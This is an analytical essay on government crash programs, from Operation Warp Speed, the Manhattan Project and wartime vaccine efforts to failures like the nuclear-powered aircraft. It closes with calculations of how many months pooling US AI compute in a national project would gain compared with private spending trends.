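American officials also overstated their lead over other countries. The White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20*, from January 2021, put the United States ahead of Britain, although Britain had started a week earlier. By 11 January, 7.7 million Americans, or 2.3% of the population, had received a first dose, compared with roughly 3.4% of the British population.

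The two kinds of gain explain a dispute about whether regulators wasted time. An essayist on the blog Maximum Progress notes that the FDA received Pfizer's data in late November but did not hold its review meeting until 10 December, while doses were waiting. He estimates that cutting the delay by three weeks would have saved 17,000 to 112,000 lives. He also argues that a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, could have brought vaccination forward to August 2020 and saved 130,000 to 350,000 lives.

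His smaller proposal is more convincing than his larger one. Officials planned to release 6.4 million Pfizer doses at once and 12.5 million Moderna doses soon after, so an earlier decision would have put vaccine into use sooner. But his calculation moves the whole vaccination campaign earlier, and from January factory output limited the pace of vaccination. Supplies in August would have been far smaller. Researchers would also have needed to prepare a suitable strain of the virus, and the first COVID-19 challenge trial, in Britain, didn't infect its first volunteers until March 2021.

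### What a month was worth

Economists have put a value on each month of acceleration, though none of the estimates shows how many months the program saved.

In the summer of 2020 the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that releasing vaccines one month sooner would be worth $155 billion. D'Souza and colleagues cite a calculation by Ahuja and others that having Warp Speed's production capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States, or $130 billion a month. Their slides give $360 billion for the same three months. The economists considered about twice Warp Speed's capacity optimal, and having that much three months sooner would have been worth $560 billion.

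These values are much lower than the $26 billion a day that people often quote as the pandemic's cost, which comes to about $780 billion a month. A vaccine that arrives a day earlier prevents less than a full day's harm, because vaccinating a country takes months. Even at $130 billion a month, Warp Speed would have repaid an $18 billion budget by saving about four days, and a $30 billion budget by saving a week.

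Some much larger figures measure the value of having vaccines at all. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported an estimate that vaccination had prevented 139,393 American deaths by 9 May 2021 and saved between $625 billion and $1.4 trillion. D'Souza and colleagues cite a later estimate of 235,000 deaths prevented over ten months, worth $2.7 trillion. The Conversable Economist (2021), an economist's blog, suggests that Warp Speed may have the highest ratio of benefits to costs of any government program in history. That may be right, but Warp Speed can be credited only with the benefits of earlier vaccination, because Pfizer's vaccine would have prevented many of the same deaths without the program.

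### The case for the program

Defenders reply that Warp Speed's achievement was organisational. Messenger RNA and the other technologies existed before 2020. The difference, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, was that the government paid for scale-up, aligned its agencies and guaranteed demand, so that companies could do in parallel what they normally do in sequence. Bonvillian (2024), in *Operation warp speed*, similarly describes the program as a successful industrial policy and credits it with vaccines in a record eight months.

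This explains the early supply of doses well but the early authorisation less well, because Pfizer also overlapped its steps, mostly at its own expense.

Defenders reply that Pfizer was in effect part of the program. The Dispatch's *Does Operation Warp Speed Deserve Credit for Pfizer's Success* reports that when a senior Pfizer scientist said the company had never been part of Warp Speed, a spokeswoman corrected her and said it took part as a supplier. James Capretta of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the site that the $1.95 billion order had helped Pfizer take on the risk. James Love, who runs a group that campaigns on drug patents, also thought the deal was more than a simple purchase, according to NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*.

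The prospect of a government purchase may have sped up Pfizer's work. A company spends more on a product when it has a certain buyer, and Pfizer could guess in the spring of 2020 that the American government would buy a working vaccine. But a government can promise to buy a vaccine without central command, a portfolio of candidates or shared logistics. If Pfizer's speed came from this kind of pull funding, it was the result of a single contract that any rich government could sign, as several did, and not of pooled resources.

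The best defence of the program is that it was insurance, since nobody knew in May 2020 that Pfizer would succeed. In the model, the leading messenger RNA candidates had about a one-in-five chance of success. Moderna might not have been able to pay for a 30,000-person trial and new production lines by itself, though it raised about $1.3 billion from investors three days after the program's launch.

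A rough calculation gives the expected time saved by that insurance. Suppose that Moderna would have finished six months later without Warp Speed. The program's support for Moderna would have brought the first vaccine forward only if Moderna succeeded and Pfizer failed. In the model, Moderna had a 21.6% chance of success, so the chance of that combination was at most 21.6% and the expected saving at most 1.3 months. The other four candidates would have added something to this. Judged by what officials knew at the time, the program was therefore worth somewhat more for the first vaccine than its results show, but the expected gain was still in months.

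Defenders can also point to other pandemic products, which had smaller budgets and looser coordination. American COVID-19 testing started more slowly than South Korea's, and critics have described the government's record on tests and treatments as sputtering. D'Souza and colleagues call the record mixed and want more research. Tests and drugs differ from vaccines in difficulty and the number of possible approaches, so looser coordination may not explain their weaker results.

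One treatment, Regeneron's antibody drug, moved as fast as the vaccines. It entered a phase 3 trial in early June 2020, had results by September and received emergency authorisation in November. According to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, an account from inside the government agency that funded the drug, the agency's trials worked best when it dealt directly with a developer and relied on the company's own staff and facilities. It had less success with centrally managed trials that tested several treatments together.

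## Surveys of many programs: failures, rivalry and contract records

The Manhattan Project, wartime radar, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed are famous because they worked, which makes them a poor sample of crash programs. Suppose governments launched twenty such programs, each with a one-in-five chance of success. About four would succeed, and someone who studied only the successes might notice that they all had large budgets and strong leaders. But if the failures had them too, neither would explain the successes.

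A survey that included the failures would avoid this problem. For American programs, the closest thing to such a survey is a list that D'Souza and colleagues compiled with a chatbot's help. Four of its eleven entries are infrastructure missions, such as the Panama Canal, which applied existing technology. The table gives the dates and costs (in 2023 dollars) of the seven innovation missions, and adds the outcome of each goal.

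| Mission | Dates | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $37 billion | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | $177 billion | Landing in July 1969, five months before the deadline |
| Space Shuttle | 1972–2011 | $266 billion | First flight in 1981, about three years late; flights never became cheap |
| GPS satellite navigation | 1973–1995 | $10 billion | Full service after 22 years |
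| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1984–1993 | $63 billion | No missile defence in space |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $7 billion | Finished two years ahead of the original plan |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | $21 billion | Vaccine within a year; 300 million doses about three months late |

Six of the seven produced something that worked, but the list favours successes. A chatbot learns which projects were important from what people have written, and people write more about the moon landing than about projects that came to nothing. The list's minimum cost of $1 billion also excludes programs that failed early, before spending that much. D'Souza and colleagues describe all seven missions as "highly prioritized", but one was a navigation system that took 22 years to complete, which is too long for a crash program.

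The list omits the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which shows how easily a failure can be left out. The program cost about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961, or roughly $10 billion in 2023 dollars. That is more than the Human Genome Project cost, and the goal was certainly tangible.

### Three expensive failures

The Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) found that when the government ended the program, nobody had flown an aircraft on nuclear power or built a prototype. A converted bomber had carried a small working reactor on test flights in the 1950s, but ordinary engines powered the plane.

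The program had some of the features that people praise in the Manhattan Project. Major General Donald Keirn held posts in both the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission from 1950 to 1959, so one person could speak for both sponsors. Two companies also worked on different engine designs. General Electric's passed air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's used a liquid to carry the heat to the engine.

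GAO blamed much of the program's failure on its changing goals, which swung between general research and an accelerated effort to build a weapon for the Air Force. Aviation Week (1963) reported the auditors' conclusion that continual reviews and reorientations had doomed the program.

The engineering difficulties may have mattered more. A history from the Department of Defense (2021) says that reactors in the 1950s were about the size of two stacked railway cabooses, and that an aircraft needed a far more demanding design than a power station or a ship. The crew also needed heavy shielding. By the end of the decade, long-range missiles could do the bomber's job, so a steadier program might only have produced an aircraft that was no longer needed.

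The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983 to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, is harder to reconcile with the case for crash programs. According to D'Souza and colleagues, it had the same four features as Apollo and the Manhattan Project, including a clear goal and a committed sponsor, yet it put no working defence into orbit.

The technology was too far from ready. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel reported that the lasers and particle beams had to become at least a hundred times better, and that it would take ten or more years of research to judge whether they would work. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and in 1993 the government turned to defences against shorter-range missiles. Some supporters say that the program put useful pressure on Soviet leaders, but that political effect did not help build the system.

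The 1971 "war on cancer" had ample funding but little central direction. Campaigners wanted a separate agency modelled on NASA, and some hoped for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976. Congress authorised about $1.5 billion over three years but kept the work within the existing medical research agency, which mostly gave grants to independent scientists. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1976.

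Doctors learned to cure many cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia in those years. But the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, kept rising until 1991. Researchers didn't yet know how cancer starts. A university group studying a chicken virus first showed in 1976, the year of the hoped-for cure, that a cancer gene comes from a gene in normal cells.

All three programs started from immature science or technology, and none was short of money by the standards of its field. But three well-known failures are as selective a sample as four well-known successes. A better comparison would keep the country, the period and the type of product the same.

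### Influenza and anthrax

American vaccine research in the Second World War comes close to this. Hoyt (2006), in *Vaccine Innovation*, counts new or much better vaccines for ten of the 28 vaccine-preventable diseases she lists for the whole twentieth century. Hoyt also co-wrote the D'Souza paper, so its claim that crash programs consolidate and apply science is a later version of her own finding rather than independent confirmation of it.

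Scientists had done most of the basic work on influenza before the Army set up its influenza commission in 1941. A London laboratory had isolated the virus in 1933, and Thomas Francis, who led the commission, had isolated a second type in 1940. Researchers also knew how to grow the virus in chick embryos and how to measure antibodies against it.

The commission therefore had to work out how to make the vaccine in bulk and show that it was safe and effective. Government contractors found that an industrial centrifuge could purify the virus on a large scale. Five drug companies made sample batches, which Francis tested in his laboratory to set common standards. In October and November 1943 he began a trial with more than 12,500 men in Army training units, and an epidemic arrived a few weeks later. By early January he had proof that the vaccine worked against type A influenza.

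Hoyt writes that the vaccine was available to the military within two years of the program's start, and D’Souza and colleagues say "less than two years". Both figures seem slightly short, since the commission began in 1941 and got its result in January 1944, between two and three years later. According to *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development*, troops received the first vaccine against both types in 1945. The pace was still impressive, but it was partly luck, since the men would have had to wait another year if the epidemic had missed that winter. The success was also temporary. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* reports that studies in 1947 found no benefit from the same vaccine, probably because the virus had changed.

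The anthrax work went to a different body, the War Research Service, which dealt with biological weapons. Its contractor in New York, Louis Julianelle, began with textbooks that treated immunisation against anthrax as more or less settled. He found that neither the commercial antisera nor sulfa drugs, the main antibacterial drugs of the time, worked. Penicillin worked in high doses but was scarce. He then tried to make vaccines from the growing bacteria, their outer capsules and their spores, and all three failed. In May 1944 he reported that he had had to redo much of the basic research.

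Hoyt gives two reasons why the War Research Service produced only one human vaccine, against botulism. Secrecy kept its scientists from sharing information as freely as the influenza researchers did, and they often worked on rare organisms that few people had studied. She considers the lack of basic knowledge more important, but the two programs differed in both ways, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

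Anthrax vaccines were also much harder to test than influenza vaccines. Influenza infects many people every winter, but the Institute of Medicine's *The Anthrax Vaccine* (2002) counts only 18 American cases of inhaled anthrax in the 20th century, so even a good vaccine would have taken years to prove. Researchers described a production method in 1954 and ran a trial among workers in goat-hair mills from 1955 to 1959, but the vaccine was not licensed until 1970, 26 years after Julianelle's report.

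Some of the science already existed in 1944. Farmers had a live anthrax vaccine for their animals, but it occasionally killed livestock, and Western doctors thought it unsuitable for people. The American government tried again much later, when biologists understood the anthrax toxins in detail. Esty says in *Defense mechanism*, an article about Hoyt's work, that more than 20 years and $1 billion had failed to produce a new vaccine. Immature science therefore probably explains much of the wartime failure, but anthrax seems to be a difficult target for other reasons too.

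### Five conditions for a mission

D’Souza and colleagues conclude that a problem suits a crash program, which they call a mission, if it meets five conditions:

- It is large, and the government is willing to treat it as a top national priority.
- It is urgent, so that losses mount every week or the result loses most of its value after a certain date.
- It needs unusual coordination between agencies and companies.
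- Someone can describe the finished product in concrete terms, which usually requires technology in the middle of the readiness scale.
- Commercial buyers would not pay enough, or not soon enough, for companies to do the work themselves.

They apply the conditions to Alzheimer's disease and advise against a full mission, because a cure would earn its maker enormous profits without government help, the number of patients is rising steadily rather than surging, and much of the basic research remains undone. They do see a case for publicly funding neglected approaches.

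D'Souza and colleagues base their conditions on economic reasoning and examples, mainly Warp Speed, and don't check whether programs that met more of them did better. A rough check against their own list casts doubt on some of the conditions. The Human Genome Project faced no emergency and still finished early, while the Strategic Defense Initiative met every condition except technical maturity and failed.

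This may be because a problem's size and urgency and the lack of private buyers determine whether a crash program is worth the money, but have little bearing on whether it will work. Success depends more on coordination and a feasible goal.

The wartime vaccine against pneumococcal pneumonia illustrates the condition about private buyers. Researchers had shown in the 1920s and 1930s that it was feasible, but companies lost interest after a new drug appeared in 1939. The Army carried on because prevention would keep more soldiers healthy than treatment would. In a trial of more than 17,000 men, four of the vaccinated half caught pneumonia, compared with 26 of the others. After the war, doctors preferred antibiotics, and the manufacturer, Squibb, stopped making the vaccine in 1954. Commercial interest returned only in the 1970s. The program gave the Army a vaccine that the market would not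 have produced, but civilians got little benefit from having it early.

The readiness condition would have ruled out the Manhattan Project, which D'Souza and colleagues treat as the model for the other programs. When the all-out effort began in December 1941, nobody had produced a chain reaction or had more than a tiny amount of either bomb material. The bomb was at level 2 or 3 on the usual technology readiness scale, well below messenger RNA vaccines in 2020.

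The difference was in what scientists could predict. Physicists could measure a tiny sample of uranium-235 and calculate roughly how a bomb would behave, while Julianelle had no way to calculate whether a vaccine made from spores would protect a soldier. Both technologies were immature, but the theory behind the bomb was much stronger. Strong theory isn't enough, however. Physicists also understood the reactor for the nuclear aircraft, but engineers couldn't make it light enough.

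The atomic bomb is also the best counterexample to the claim that crash programs "rarely generate" new science. The first chain reaction, the measurements that ruled out the plutonium gun, and implosion all came after the all-out effort had begun. If these count as applications of known physics, the claim still holds, so it is hard to test without an agreed definition of new science.

Radar fits the claim better, because the Radiation Laboratory started from the British magnetron. MIT claimed in 1946 that the laboratory's five years of work had advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years, but MIT was describing its own laboratory, and the number can't be checked.

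The wartime record is also biased because the research office's leaders preferred to apply existing science. In a 1945 letter that Hoyt cites, Conant wrote that talented people in pure science should direct themselves, while those in applied science should keep to a chosen target. Managers who believed this would choose few projects that needed new science, so their programs may have produced little new science partly because they seldom attempted it.

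### Rivals inside the same effort

Groves had treated his uranium plants as competitors, and after the war the American government used rivalry on a larger scale. In September 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. Edward Teller had campaigned for it because he thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb.

Livermore did not speed up the first hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested its device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened, though the campaign for a rival laboratory may have put some pressure on Los Alamos. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, released much less energy than its scientists expected, and so did its first hydrogen device in 1954.

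Historians give Livermore more credit for the Polaris missile, which the Navy launched from submarines. In 1956 Teller promised a warhead of about one megaton, light enough for a small missile, within five years, while Los Alamos scientists were more cautious. His promise helped persuade the Navy to design a smaller missile, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with a Livermore warhead. Engineers later found that the warhead's safety device could jam and prevent it from exploding, and they had to rebuild much of the stock. Rivalry probably brought the weapon into service sooner, but some of the time saved came from accepting a less reliable design.

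Polaris also began when a joint program split up. In 1955 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, told the Army and Navy to develop one medium-range missile together, the Jupiter, while the Air Force built the Thor. Jupiter used liquid fuel, which was dangerous in a submarine, and in December 1956 the Navy left the joint project to build a solid-fuel missile. It first planned to have Polaris ready around 1963, but moved the date to 1960 after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. The Navy met the new date by accepting a shorter range for the first version.

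The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote a history of Polaris, credited the program's success largely to managers who were good at winning support and keeping critics away. He thought its famous planning charts contributed little. By his account, the Navy team gained speed from independence and a secure budget.

The rivalry between Thor and Jupiter had less effect on the schedule. Jupiter flew its full range in May 1957, and Thor had its first successful flight that September. The government paid for two similar missiles and gained very little time on either. The most useful result was probably a heat shield. The Air Force had chosen heat sinks to protect warheads during re-entry, a preference Scherer later criticised. The Army used a coating that burned away slowly and carried the heat away. In August 1957 it recovered a nose cone that had survived re-entry this way, and the Air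 Force later adopted the method for its own long-range missiles. A single missile program under Air Force scientists might have taken longer to adopt it.

The race to read the human genome gives clearer dates, because the public project had published a plan before its rival appeared. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon called Celera, that planned to read the genome by 2001 for about $300 million. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the public work, almost doubled its support. In the autumn the public project moved its finishing date to 2003 and added a rough draft for 2001, which it moved to 2000 the next year.

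Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original date. Historians and journalists who followed the race generally agree that Celera hurried the public project. Two years is an upper limit on Celera's effect, for two reasons. Both teams bought faster sequencing machines that came on the market at about the same time. Two of the public project's leaders had also proposed a quick draft in the mid-1990s, before Celera existed, though their colleagues had not adopted it.

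Celera's speed depended partly on data that the public project posted online every day, but Celera restricted access to its own data. The economist Heidi Williams later found that these restrictions, which covered the genes Celera sequenced first until the public project caught up, reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20–30%. Competition thus produced the sequence sooner, but the secrecy that came with it slowed some of the work that used the sequence.

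In all these cases, one government could afford to support both rivals or respond to an outside one. The gains came mostly from a second team's different idea of what was possible, such as a lighter warhead, a different heat shield or a quicker draft. Where the two teams made nearly the same product, as with Thor and Jupiter, the government gained little from funding the second.

### What the contract records measure

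Case histories can't show how typical any of this is. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, tried to measure the effects of the wartime research office statistically, using all 2,254 of its contracts and more than 3,100 patented inventions it funded. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

They divided the country into clusters, each being one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT's radar laboratory was. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded. In Middlesex communications this was 45.5%. They then followed the number of patents in each cluster every year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their equation is:

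ln(patents in the cluster in year t) = βₜ × ln(share funded by the office) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year + error.

The cluster constant removes lasting differences between places, and the year constant removes changes common to all clusters. βₜ measures how much the gap between heavily and lightly funded clusters had changed by year t, compared with 1930.

The gap in patenting between funded and unfunded clusters barely changed before 1940, widened during the war, shrank briefly afterwards, and then grew for decades. Doubling a cluster's funded share, for example from 10% to 20%, was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding. Communications patents in Middlesex rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and were more than ten times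 their 1935 level by 1965.

The main weakness of this design is that the office may have picked places and fields that were about to grow anyway. Gross and Sampat answer that it chose problems for their immediate military use, and that the clusters had been growing in parallel before the war. They also find that later federal money and the original contractors' patents don't explain the growth. They think new firms and inventors gathered around the wartime centres and kept the growth going.

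These are differences between places, so they overstate the gain to the country. An engineer who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts would raise patenting in one cluster and lower it in another. To estimate the national effect, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. After the war, American patents in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more than patents in the same fields abroad, relative to unfunded fields. Some of this difference may reflect war damage to European electronics firms or later American military orders.

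The evidence is strongest on the direction of invention. Radar and related devices made up 6.6% of the office's patents but only 0.2% of all American patents from 1933 to 1940. The fields favoured during the war remained larger in the United States for at least 25 years.

The study counts patents per year, which doesn't measure time saved. A higher count in 1960 could mean that the program had developed existing ideas sooner, produced inventions that would otherwise never have existed, or drawn inventors away from other fields.

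The study also does not compare pooled work with dispersed work. All the contracts came from one office, and the study measures how much of a cluster's invention that office paid for, whether the work took place in one large laboratory or in many small ones. Gross and Sampat acknowledge a similar limit when they write that it is difficult to know, "lacking a counterfactual", whether favouring elite universities was the most efficient way to run wartime research.

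## Calculations of what pooling compute would do for AI

No government has merged its AI companies, so analysts cannot compare a pooled AI program's finishing date with a rival's and have to calculate the effect of pooling instead. Berg and Ho published the most detailed calculation in July 2025 at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They asked how large a training run the United States could carry out if one organisation controlled the chips and the country spent the same share of national income on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

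They estimated that pooling compute could allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run at the time, which trained xAI's Grok 3, and about 10,000 times the run that trained GPT-4. The estimate covers only the size of the run, not whether more compute would also yield more ideas.

### From Apollo's budget to a training run

Berg and Ho assume that the government spends NASA's peak share of national income, or $244 billion a year today, for three years. The total, $732 billion, is about four times what all of Apollo cost in 2023 dollars and 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, largely because the economy is much bigger now.

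They turn the money into a training run as follows:

- 80% of the money buys hardware, and the rest covers other costs.
- A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, judging by Nvidia's H100 chip. This works out at about $45,000 a chip.
- Chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the second year's money buys 1.3 times as much as the first year's, and the third year's buys 1.69 times as much.
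- The run uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips reach 40% of their top speed.

Multiplied together:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho then check this against the chip market. They value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, after allowing for wear, and expect American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on more. By the end of 2027 the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimate that one 100-day run using all of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The speed assumptions from the budget calculation would give about 1.9 × 10²⁹, so their market estimate looks somewhat high. Their headline figure lies between the two.

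The market estimate includes no government money. In mid-2025 private buyers were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-sized program would. Berg and Ho note this, and it means their national project would add very little money. It would mainly put the chips under one owner and use them for one task.

### Electricity for 27 million chips

Berg and Ho estimate that a single site with that many chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. They think the government could manage this, since companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give its orders priority. The power plants would cost about $8 billion, roughly 1% of the project's budget.

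Later figures suggest that 7.4 GW is too low. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $732 billion would pay for about 19 GW. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that efficiency, 27 million H100s would need 30 GW, or about 15 GW if chips became 40% more efficient each year for two years, as Berg and Ho assume. Their estimate may be too low because they assumed that a chip running at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its top power.

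The planned gas plants would not be enough for 15 to 19 GW. The project could spread the chips over several sites, and Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case. But electricity would then be a real constraint on the schedule, while they treat it as a minor one.

Private companies are also moving towards sites of this size. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it stood at the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025. If that pace continued, one site would hold the equivalent of 27 million H100s around spring 2029, about 15 months after Berg and Ho's date.

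### Turning a merger into months

A merger multiplies the compute of the largest project once. Call the multiplier k, and suppose the largest project's compute would have grown g-fold a year anyway. Without the merger, it would have reached the same size after t years, where gᵗ = k. Therefore:

Time gained in years = ln k / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If k and g are both 4, the gain is one year. Berg and Ho think consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. They compare this with a trend of fourfold growth a year, which gives a gain of 12 to 14 months, hence their estimate of about a year. The table shows the gain for other values.

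| Multiplier from merging (k) | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3.5 | 16 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 4.5 | 20 months | 13 months | 11 months |

The merger saves more time when growth is slower, because each doubling it supplies would otherwise have taken longer. The logarithm also limits the effect of errors in the budget. If Apollo's true peak was 0.4% of GDP, as the Congressional Research Service reports, the project could buy half as much compute, and the run would come only six months later.

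Merging labs gives a one-time jump in compute but does not make it grow faster afterwards. Suppose four labs each have 100 units of compute and grow fourfold a year. Separately, each has 400 units after one year and 1,600 after two. If they merge at the start, the merged lab has 400 units immediately, 1,600 after one year and 6,400 after two. It stays one year ahead of where a separate lab would have been, and this lead does not grow because there are no more labs to merge with.

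Berg and Ho's larger claim, that a full national project would be about two years early, implies a 16-fold jump in training compute at the same growth rate. Merging accounts for a four- or fivefold increase, which leaves a factor of three or four to explain. Extra money can't explain much of it, since the budget matches what private buyers would have spent. Most of it probably comes from putting every chip on one run for 100 days.

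Labs don't normally put most of their compute into one training run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers, and most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that wanted a much larger run could stop some of that work without merging with anyone, though it would run fewer experiments and earn less revenue during the run. About half of the two-year gain therefore seems to come from how the project would use its chips rather than from pooling them.

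### How much compute the labs hold

Berg and Ho give their multiplier of four or five without showing how they reached it. It can now be checked against Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates, in millions of H100 equivalents, how much compute the five largest American labs by compute had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range |
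|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.13 | |

The five labs together have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, so merging them would gain about 11 months if compute grows fourfold a year, and nine months if it grows fivefold. The ranges are wide because Epoch AI has to infer most of the figures from power use, spending and company statements. Google and Meta also don't fully disclose how they divide their chips between their labs and other businesses. If OpenAI is at the top of its range and the others are at the bottom of theirs, the multiplier is only 2.4. If four of the labs are about equal, it could be 4.6. The gain would then be between about seven and 13 months.

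Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install instead of three. OpenAI had 10–15% of the total, and these five labs together probably had less than half. The remaining chips run, for example, smaller developers' models, free models that anyone can download, and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

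A government could also pool the chips outside the AI labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. On the higher worldwide figure, that would be about 11.5 million H100 equivalents, 6.6 times what OpenAI has, and pooling it would gain 16 months. That is five months more than merging the labs would gain, but the government would have to take chips from advertising, cloud customers and thousands of other firms.

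Even merging the labs would not by itself bring their chips together. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world total. The merged lab would inherit rental contracts with different owners for different kinds of chips in different places. A government that wanted to use all those chips in one training run would have to renegotiate the contracts or use emergency powers.

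The multiplier is also likely to shrink without any government action, because compute is already becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's compute tripled. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the industry. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. If two equal labs ended up with nearly all the frontier compute, merging them would double the leader's compute and gain six months.

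The merged lab would also reach limits on its growth sooner than the separate labs would. If its compute could grow only threefold a year, in line with the world's supply of chips, while OpenAI's alone would have grown fourfold, the gain from merging would fall from 11 months at the start to about six months two years later.

### Spending in 2026 against the yardstick

Private spending has since far exceeded Berg and Ho's benchmark. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. That spending would be about 2.3% of American GDP, nearly three times NASA's peak share and more than five times the Manhattan Project's.

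The comparison overstates AI spending, because the four companies' totals include warehouses, ordinary computing and construction in other countries. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) counts only spending above the 2022 level, adds other companies, and uses announced projects to work out how much is in the United States. It estimates American AI investment at $581 billion in 2026.

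Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, uses official statistics to make a narrower estimate, covering AI-related buildings, computers and networking equipment, and gets a much lower figure of about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Timing explains some of the gap, since the four companies spent 22% more in the third quarter than in the second. But Goldman Sachs also checked its figure against official statistics and got nearly $600 billion, so the two estimates differ on how much of the country's computer spending is due to AI.

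| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at its Apollo peak, scaled to today's economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| AI computing infrastructure in the United States, early 2026 (Juniewicz) | About $250 billion | 0.8% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | $581 billion | 1.8% |
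| All investment by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

Even on the lowest estimate, private companies were putting as much of the country's income into AI in early 2026 as the country put into NASA at its peak. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may soon exceed that share alone. It plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Companies often miss such plans, but the planned amount is larger than the yearly budget Berg and Ho gave their national project.

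TechRadar cites a Reuters comparison of total costs that shows an even larger gap, with nearly $1.6 trillion for AI since 2013, against $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. This comparison is less informative about a crash program, because the AI figure adds up 13 years of spending by many companies with different aims.

Chips are also arriving earlier than expected. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the pace Epoch AI finds since 2024, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of the year, with 38 million in the United States. Some of those chips will not yet be installed, but the country will probably have the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected at the end of 2027 about a year early. Ordinary investment would then have brought their total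 forward by as much as they thought a merger would bring forward the largest training run.

An Apollo-sized budget would speed up AI less than the comparison with the 1960s suggests. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $244 billion buys 6.4 GW. Outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. If the government gave the extra capacity to one of them, that lab would roughly double its compute and gain about seven months. Spread over the whole industry, the same money would raise American AI investment by 42% and gain about three months.

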